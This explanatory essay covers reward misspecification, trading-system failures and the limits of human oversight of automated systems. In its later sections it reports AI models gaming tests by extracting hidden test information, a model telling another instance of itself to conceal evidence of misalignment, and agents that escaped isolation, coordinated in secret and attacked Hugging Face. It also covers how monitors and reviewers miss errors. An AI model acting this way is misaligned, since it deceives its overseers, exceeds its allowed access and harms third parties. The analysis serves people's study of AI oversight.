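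In AI, the reward function is the counterpart of the contract. It sets how many points a program that learns by trial and error earns for each action in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in it for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program with the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The program scored highly by circling near the targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe errors of this kind as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

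They then ask why incomplete contracts usually work anyway. Suppose a robot earns points for each box it carries across a room, and a vase that wasn't there during training now stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because doing so doesn't affect its points. A worker paid per box walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows a court might make her pay for the damage and her employer might fire her, and she would feel she had done wrong. Courts and shared norms have in effect added a term to her contract, but the robot has neither unless somebody builds them in.

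A rule against breaking vases would not be enough. People would accept a broken vase if the boxes held equipment that injured people urgently needed, but not if the vase were sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore don't recommend writing a community's norms into the program, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want programs that can consult norms outside their own reward function, as the worker does.

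Ignorance of norms is probably a smaller obstacle than it was in 2018, because language models now learn from huge amounts of human writing. If asked, a current model would almost certainly answer that the carrier should avoid the vase. But the worker also has reasons to act on what she knows, and training may or may not give a model anything comparable.

### An objective that omits one good

An objective can do damage by leaving out one thing, even if everything in it is worth having. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically model an AI system that moves limited resources between several goods but is scored on only some of the goods its user values.

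Suppose a trading firm has a program that divides nine hours of computing time each night among three jobs: finding trades, planning how to carry them out, and checking for errors. A job that gets *h* hours produces √*h* units of value, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The true value of the night's work is the total from all three jobs. The best split is three hours each, which gives 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20 units.

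The errors that checking prevents are hard to measure, so the firm's objective counts only the first two jobs. The program starts from the equal split and moves hours out of checking as long as this raises its score.

| Hours for checking | Hours for each other job | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

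Anyone who watched only the score would think the program kept improving. But losing the first two hours of checking lowers the true value by 0.20, and losing the last hour lowers it by another 0.76.

A program that pursued its score less aggressively would thus do much less harm, and economists have found something similar for people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work from 1991 in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job includes some tasks that are easy to measure and others that aren't, the employer may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable ones. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better.

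Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. Both assume that the goods compete for resources and that the score rises with every good it counts. The first is that if the program settles on a final allocation, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level, as checking does here. The second is that true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, however terrible, but this needs two further conditions:

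- For any level of value, the achievable states worth at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without reaching a state that is either impossible or worth less than that level.
- At least one omitted good can fall far enough.

The computing example fails the second condition because checking cannot get less than zero hours, so the true value never drops below 4.24. For unlimited harm, the omitted good has to be able to keep getting worse, as a debt can. Suppose that goods can fall below zero and that an amount *x* of any good is worth −2⁻ˣ, so the harm doubles with every unit lost. If the omitted good can fall to −10, the program gives the other two 9.5 each, and the true value is about −1,000. If it can fall to −20, the true value is about −1 million.

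In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth says he thinks the compactness condition misses what matters. He points out that it excludes every measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although leaving goods out of the score can do harm there too. He proposes instead that pursuing the score will eventually make things worse than they are now if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's.

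In the computing example, the firm can get at most 4.24 without checking. So the program leaves the firm worse off if the firm starts above 4.24, and better off if it starts below, such as by spending all nine hours on checking, which is worth 3. Neth's test is more useful to a firm than the original theorem because it compares the result with what the firm already has. It also helps explain why a crude objective can help a badly run organisation and harm a well-run one.

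Both versions concern where the program ends up, and Neth notes that they don't imply how soon it gets there. One of the reviewers' concerns was how closely the model resembles current AI systems, according to NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

One remedy is to stop the program from changing anything the objective leaves out. If the firm fixes checking at three hours, the program can only move the other six between the first two jobs, so any rise in the score is also a rise in true value. But the firm has to know what to fix, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

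### Precise rules and broad standards

The firm could write one instruction broad enough to cover everything it cares about, instead of listing each thing. Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as "sell at most 2,000 shares a minute", from broad standards, such as "trade in an orderly way".

With the rule, the firm knows beforehand what it may do. But the rule permits selling 2,000 shares a minute on a quiet afternoon when everyone else together trades 1,000, which few people would call orderly. The standard covers that afternoon, the panic, and situations nobody has imagined, because it postpones the decision about what counts as orderly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap deliberately because they expect a judge or other third party to fill it later with better information.

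Leaving the meaning of "orderly" to be decided later suits human traders better than trading programs. A trader can judge what is orderly on a given afternoon and defend that judgment to a regulator afterwards, but a program needs a number when it trades. If the engineers supply one, they turn the standard back into a rule, with the gaps that rules have. If they let a language model judge each minute what is orderly, they keep the standard, but its meaning now depends on the model's output, and the firm may not find out how the model interprets it until the shares have been sold. A regulator who disagrees can punish the firm months later, which may improve next year's program but comes too late to help the client.

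So it makes sense to use rules for harms people can foresee and measure, and standards for the rest. The FCA's requirements for trading algorithms combine the two by setting an exact volume for the yearly stress test but only loosely describing the adverse scenarios firms must plan for.

### Meeting the letter of a task

Software tests give AI models very precise objectives, and recent models sometimes meet them in ways that the test designers did not want. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks,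 which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

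The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. If they counted as failures, which is METR's usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they counted as successes, it was over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

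METR's definition of cheating covers two different problems. A bug in the test environment is like the vase, a gap nobody had thought of, but a model that uses a disallowed strategy is breaking a written rule. A more complete specification would therefore have prevented only some of the cheating. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend only on Sol.

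OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Correcting the system later

A specification doesn't have to be complete if somebody can correct the system in time. People who sign incomplete contracts often plan to renegotiate them, and Wiener demanded certainty about the purpose only for machines that nobody can interrupt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this possibility to their model by having a person look at what the program has done at regular intervals and either give it a new objective or switch it off. When checking is down to one hour, for example, another hour of checking would add 0.41 units of value, while another hour in either of the other jobs would add only 0.24. The firm would notice this, add checking to the objective, and restore some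 of the lost hours.

They prove that a person can secure steady improvement by repeatedly choosing the goods that matter most at the time, at least until all of them matter about equally. This requires that the program not waste resources, that it change the world slowly enough for people to react, and that it leave them able to change the objective. If the program might waste resources without limit, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

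The three-setting program broke the speed condition during the panic. But a person can also act too late when the machine is slow. The owner of the bottle factory had six months to stop production but didn't know there was any reason to. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand for lack of information about their body's position.

Neth's main objection is that, to choose the right objective each time, people would have to measure every good and how much it matters, and if they could do that they would hardly need a simplified objective. He finds a more modest policy plausible, which is to pursue the objective until things start getting worse and then stop. But somebody still has to notice the decline and work out its cause. A firm that has stopped checking for errors may go a year without a serious one and conclude that it was right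 to stop. When losses do come, a general fall in the market may have caused them.

A capable system may also resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised the possibility that a robot that predicts a change to its reward function could withhold information to prevent the change. In 2026, OpenAI told METR about incidents, including some in which a model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (aims or conduct at odds with what the developer wants). METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, much of which was fairly overt. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outside testers cannot rule this out by examining a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

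## What happened when trading programs and AI agents did what nobody had ordered?

People can correct a system only after they notice that it has gone wrong, and financial markets have the longest record of how this happens. Regulators have reconstructed several trading failures almost minute by minute. Three of these failures, and an attack that AI agents carried out in 2026, show what people had ordered, who could have foreseen or stopped the trouble, and who answered for it.

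### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. No economic news could explain these price changes.

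Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), concentrates on one seller, a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. At 2:32 p.m. it began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, another index of large American companies. The seller used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. For legal reasons the staff did not name the company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

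The three-setting program uses this same selling rule, apart from the percentage. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and if the market trades 50,000, it sells 4,500. It sells 4,500 whether the extra 40,000 contracts went to pension funds that want to keep them or were the same few contracts passing back and forth between other programs.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little, can produce a lot of volume of the second kind. Suppose they buy the program's 900 contracts and resell them to one another, so that each contract changes hands twelve times in a minute. That makes 10,800 trades, and the program would sell 9 per cent of that number, or 972 contracts, in the next minute. Its sales would therefore grow every minute even if nobody else traded. If each contract changed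 hands eleven times, the program would sell 891 contracts in the next minute, and its sales would keep shrinking.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the selling at first, and the program responded to the rising volume by sending more orders, CNNMoney (2010) reported from the findings. The high-frequency traders then started selling too, and rapidly traded contracts among themselves until the low prices attracted longer-term buyers.

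CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied the next day that the seller's orders were legitimate and consistent with market practice. It pointed out that the seller made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume makes up a smaller share of trading when volume is growing, and only 4.5 per cent if volume doubles from one minute to the next. So in a spiral, this rule would produce roughly the small share seen in the steepest minutes, and by then the program had been selling for about ten minutes. The second figure is better evidence, because it means that the program sold fewer than 37,500 contracts into a falling market. CME Group had its own reputation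 to protect, and five years later it still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash (CME Group, 2015).

An automatic control may have ended the fall. At 2:45:28 the exchange's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost immediately. Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that the pause was the reason. Reports of share trades had been arriving later and later, and at about the same moment the data service began to label them as delayed. Traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted the data may have returned because of the labels, though the researchers call this explanation preliminary.

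### The man who paid for the crash

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept several very large sell orders in the E-mini market for more than four hours on the day of the crash. It moved them over 81,000 times to keep them a few steps away from the market price, where nobody was likely to accept them. They made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders. Sarao or his program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest fall.

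Sarao admitted that his spoofing had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million for spoofing over several years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he also pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and that he had made at least $12.8 million from the scheme. The original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to one year of home detention, after prosecutors asked her not to send him back to jail. He had already spent four months there and had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

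He probably didn't cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every E-mini order in the data, to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no relationship to later prices. They think the crash would probably have happened without him, and that the seller's program and the nervous market are enough to explain it. Even if his orders were necessary for the crash, they argue, nobody, including him, could have foreseen that effect. They wrote before he pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't contradict them, because he admitted contributing to an imbalance of orders, which is much less than causing a crash.

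They also concede that they can't settle the matter, because some program may have been scanning for exactly the kind of order that Sarao placed. Outside analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that were active that day, and they can't rerun the whole market the way a firm can rerun its own trading.

Sarao was punished for deliberately deceiving other traders, but the seller, Waddell & Reed, had deceived nobody. In October 2010, the Los Angeles Times reported that officials were avoiding the question of whether they might investigate or punish the firm. Waddell & Reed could have set a minimum price or capped the number of contracts sold per minute. A firm that wants protection in a falling market has some reason not to set a minimum price, because the program would stop selling just when the firm most needs to sell. That reason applies less to a cap, which would only have made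 the sale take longer.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened, in findings that the firm neither admitted nor denied.

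One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in it, Power Peg, included a counter that stopped the function once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

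In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch on reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began trading with no counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

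This program was not learned from data, nor was it opaque in principle. Anyone who had read the code on the eighth server could have predicted its behaviour quite exactly, but nobody at Knight knew the code was there.

The firm had several chances to find out. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The screen they were watching did not display limits, so only someone who already knew the limit could see that the firm had exceeded it.

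The technology team then tried to find the fault while the program went on trading. One attempt was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well. The case shows that human intervention can make a failure worse. The staff had full access to the program and every reason to hurry, but they had misdiagnosed the problem and so spread it. Disconnecting the program from the market would have required no diagnosis, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do that.

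Knight had good reason to expect erroneous orders, even if nobody there could have been expected to foresee this sequence of events. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight changed the system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its controls could stop wrong orders whatever their source. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred, and concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have averted the whole of the later loss.

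Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to limit the risks of their market access. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

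The SEC brought its case against the firm, and its findings do not name the technician who missed the server. That seems right, since people copying files to servers will sometimes miss one, and it was the firm's job to plan for that. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with it. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 but did not notice a drafting error, and so certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

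### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Ten years later, a firm with many more safeguards had the opposite problem. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows how much of the order got past each safeguard.

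| Stage | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|
| The order as the trader entered it | $444 billion |
| After blocks in the order-entry system | $196 billion |
| After further blocks in the trading system | $189 billion |
| After the trading system suspended 242 orders | about $26 billion |
| Actually sold when the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The order-entry system had hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which a trader can. It showed warnings from both in one window with 711 lines, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that 65 of these warnings came from hard blocks. The trader overrode all the others, then clicked "OK" in a second window that gave the total value of the remaining shares, about $196 billion, and asked for confirmation.

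Formally, a human approved the order twice. But probably nobody would knowingly approve a sale of $196 billion, so the approvals show only that the trader clicked. Citigroup's traders could dismiss several hundred warnings as quickly as one, and the FCA faulted the firm for never reconsidering this design.

The program that carried out the sale did less damage than the people who approved the sale. It spread each order over the rest of the trading day, aiming for the average price that other traders would get. As a result, it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion in the 14 minutes between the trader's entry and the cancellation, though that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Waddell & Reed's program had no such limit on its speed, because it tied its pace only to trading volume.

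Citigroup also had staff to monitor these trades, but the team that normally did so was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts and passed none of them on. A separate risk team used software that filtered out nearly all the alerts, and it sent its first e-mail at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Meanwhile, people at the firm were searching newswires to find out why European prices were falling. An index of European shares outside Britain had dropped by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. Both regulators wrote only that the sales coincided with the falls, not that they caused them.

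A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's corresponding desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but its London desk had none. The London system had a limit on each single stock, but it was $2 billion. Citigroup lowered it to $250 million afterwards.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms in Britain, had repeatedly warned Citigroup since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. The firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses, and a mishandled order had cost it $2.7 million in May 2018. The regulator acknowledged that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviewers had identified. But Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never sent a test order through all of them together, which might have exposed the gaps between them.

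Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England, after a 30 per cent reduction for settling. They fined the firm for failings in its controls and monitoring, and treated the typing error as the sort of mistake that controls should catch. The trader who made the error also found it and cancelled the order.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

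The three trading programs could do only a few things, such as place, change or cancel an order. An AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do far more. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 agents could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

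OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

People had ordered the evaluation, and the attack seems to have resulted from the agents' attempts to do well in it. Samuel would have called the attack a subsidiary intention, but no programmer had written a rule that led the agents from the evaluation to Hugging Face.

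Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them. OpenAI published a technical report in August and announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. At the end of that month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

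### Gaps that somebody could have found

Each case has an omission in it, along with an instruction that looked reasonable to the person who gave it.

| Case | Instruction | What people left out | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of recent volume | A cap on speed, or a lowest price | The exchange paused trading; the program finished after about 20 minutes |
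| Knight Capital | Fill 212 customer orders | A second check of the servers; a position limit that could block orders | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes |
| Citigroup | Sell $58 million of shares, mistyped as $444 billion | A hard block on the order's total value | The trader cancelled after 14 minutes |
| Hugging Face | Complete an evaluation of hacking skill | Isolation that worked, and monitoring that caught its failure | OpenAI moved to contain the agents after nine days |

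People at Knight and Citigroup could have limited the program at little cost but had not done so, which counts against calling trading programs uncontrollable. But this evidence is biased, because regulators publish findings like these when a firm has broken a rule, so their cases nearly always include something the firm should have done. In hindsight, anyone can also find a step that would have prevented a disaster. A fairer test is whether somebody could have found the gap in the controls before the loss.

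Knight and Citigroup fail that test badly. Knight had lost millions to erroneous orders less than a year before, and Citigroup's supervisors had been complaining about its controls for four years. The flash crash is a less clear case. Waddell & Reed could see from the rule alone that its program would sell faster in a busy market, whatever the reason for the activity, but not how other firms' programs would respond. Aldrich and colleagues compare the crash with an afternoon in August 2011 when the exchange handled even more messages and prices followed a very similar path but did not suddenly collapse. The same selling rule might well have done no harm on another day.

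The OpenAI case partly belongs in the same category as Knight and Citigroup, because a company that tests whether agents can break into computers has good reason to expect that they may break into the wrong one. OpenAI also had a more specific warning. In June, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tests by looking for hidden information about them. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, but the agents seem to have been looking for the same kind of information.

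The remedy is harder for agents, though. A firm can check each order a trading program places, but no single check covers everything an agent might do with a computer and a network connection. The agent's developer has to limit what it can reach and find out quickly if the limit fails. The 1,200 agents also communicated with one another. They could share what they had found, and more than half of them joined in, whereas copies of a selling program affect one another only through the market.

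In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another agent got past its network restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models. Repeated incidents alone do not prove that agents are uncontrollable, since Citigroup also had a series of them. But Citigroup could have copied the block it was missing from its own New York office, where it had been tested for nine years, while OpenAI had no comparable control to copy.

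## Can a human supervisor keep control while the system runs?

Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistyped order after 14 minutes, whereas OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. How fast people can stop a running system depends heavily on what they arranged before it started. Trading firms use four main arrangements, and developers of AI agents use versions of them.

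| Arrangement | With the three-setting program | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop: a person approves each action | The operator approves every sale, once a minute | Time to think about each action |
| Human on the loop: a person watches and can intervene | The operator watches from three o'clock until the close | Information that shows trouble early |
| Pre-trade limit: separate code blocks forbidden orders | The code blocks any purchase above £10 | Somebody who thought of the limit beforehand |
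| Kill switch: a person cancels all orders at once | The operator cancels every order that nobody has yet accepted | A safe state to stop in |

The people involved must also be competent enough to tell a bad action from a merely surprising one, and have enough authority to overrule whoever profits from the program. Wood and Rebera point out that putting a person in or on the loop does not guarantee any of this, and that nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading.

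The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. That is $6 million a second, so a supervisor who gets an alert after five seconds and needs another 30 to understand it will act after the program has sent $210 million of orders. A limit that blocks all orders once their total value reaches $10 million would stop the program in under two seconds, without anyone having to understand the fault.

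At such speeds, people can control the program only through limits they set beforehand. But limits cover only the kinds of trouble that somebody foresaw, so a firm still needs people to watch for the rest.

### A million decisions a day

Suppose a bank's AI agents make a million decisions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If people spent a minute on each decision, the bank would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. So it uses a monitor, a program that flags suspicious decisions for a person to review. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

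harmful decisions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

harmless decisions flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The reviewers therefore get about 10,010 alerts a day, and roughly one in a thousand is real. At a minute each, reviewing them takes 167 hours, which would occupy 21 people for eight hours without a break.

Each reviewer handles about 480 alerts a day and sees a real one roughly every other day. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A manager who looks only at how often reviewers are right would have trouble telling a careful reviewer from one who doesn't read the alerts.

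People also miss more when there is little to find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants looked for tools among other objects, rather like airport staff screening luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. At that higher rate, the bank's reviewers would miss about three of the ten harmful decisions every day. Reading a decision differs from searching an image, but real alerts are ten times rarer at the bank than tools were in the hardest version of the experiment.

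Reducing the monitor's false alarms would help the reviewers much more than raising its catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent finds one more harmful decision about every eleven days. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent leaves about 1,010 alerts a day, of which one in a hundred is real, and two or three people can handle that many.

Alternatively, the bank could have a second monitor check the first one's alerts. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 110 alerts remain, of which one in eleven is real, and one person can review them in under two hours. But two monitors built on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second would remove few of the false alerts.

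These figures also depend on alerts arriving evenly, but alerts tend to cluster when markets are in trouble. If alerts came at ten times the usual rate for one hour, 21 reviewers would end the hour more than 11,000 behind. They would need almost nine hours to catch up even if no more arrived. Citigroup's monitoring desk had only 284 alerts on the morning of the mistyped order and passed none of them on.

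In her June 2026 speech, Breeden doubted that a person can realistically be in the loop for everything an agent does. She was discussing agents that trade and agents that shop and pay for people, and noted that people still carry out most of the payments for now. The arithmetic supports her if a person has to approve every action. But if only 100 of the bank's million decisions move more than £1 million, one person reviewing only those can spend almost five minutes on each.

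### Do people correct the machine?

A reviewer may not recognise a harmful decision as harmful. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and several experiments have measured how often it leads people to accept mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who got correct advice. All 44 had recently taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so such training evidently does not fully protect doctors from bad advice. The experiment was small, though, and doctors who see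 a patient have more information than a written case provides.

Experience helps supervisors catch a system's errors, but not enough to make them reliable. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All groups gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 46 per cent.

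In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error, which made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A firm that makes its staff fill in a form only when they overrule the system should therefore expect them to agree with it too often.

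Not all studies find that people trust machines too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with over 2,800 participants, almost half of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. People may defer to advice whatever its source, which would still be a problem for a firm that relies on them to catch its program's errors.

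People can also overrule the machine when it is right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people.

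A supervisor seems to add most when they have information that the machine lacks. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault once produced wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they had no way of knowing about the fault. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up other records. In a similar example from Wood and Rebera, software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard checks the video and sees no weapon. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary of what it did has nothing to check that summary against.

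### Who takes the blame when oversight fails

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that the evidence does not show that people can do what these policies require of them. More seriously, he argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person who has the last word. He proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit its case to public review.

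Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since the agency wants to use the algorithm and can pay for the tests. If applied strictly, though, the proposal might block an imperfect algorithm that still improves on the decisions officials make unaided. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest this could happen with bail.

When an automated system fails, the human overseeing it can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators were blamed for failing to notice that a valve had stuck open, although a light on their panel showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close,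 not whether it had closed.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but she had to stay ready to brake in a car that almost always drove itself without trouble, which is as hard as the bank reviewers' job because trouble is so rare. Investigators found that Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off during automated driving, and that the car's software had never classified the victim as a pedestrian.

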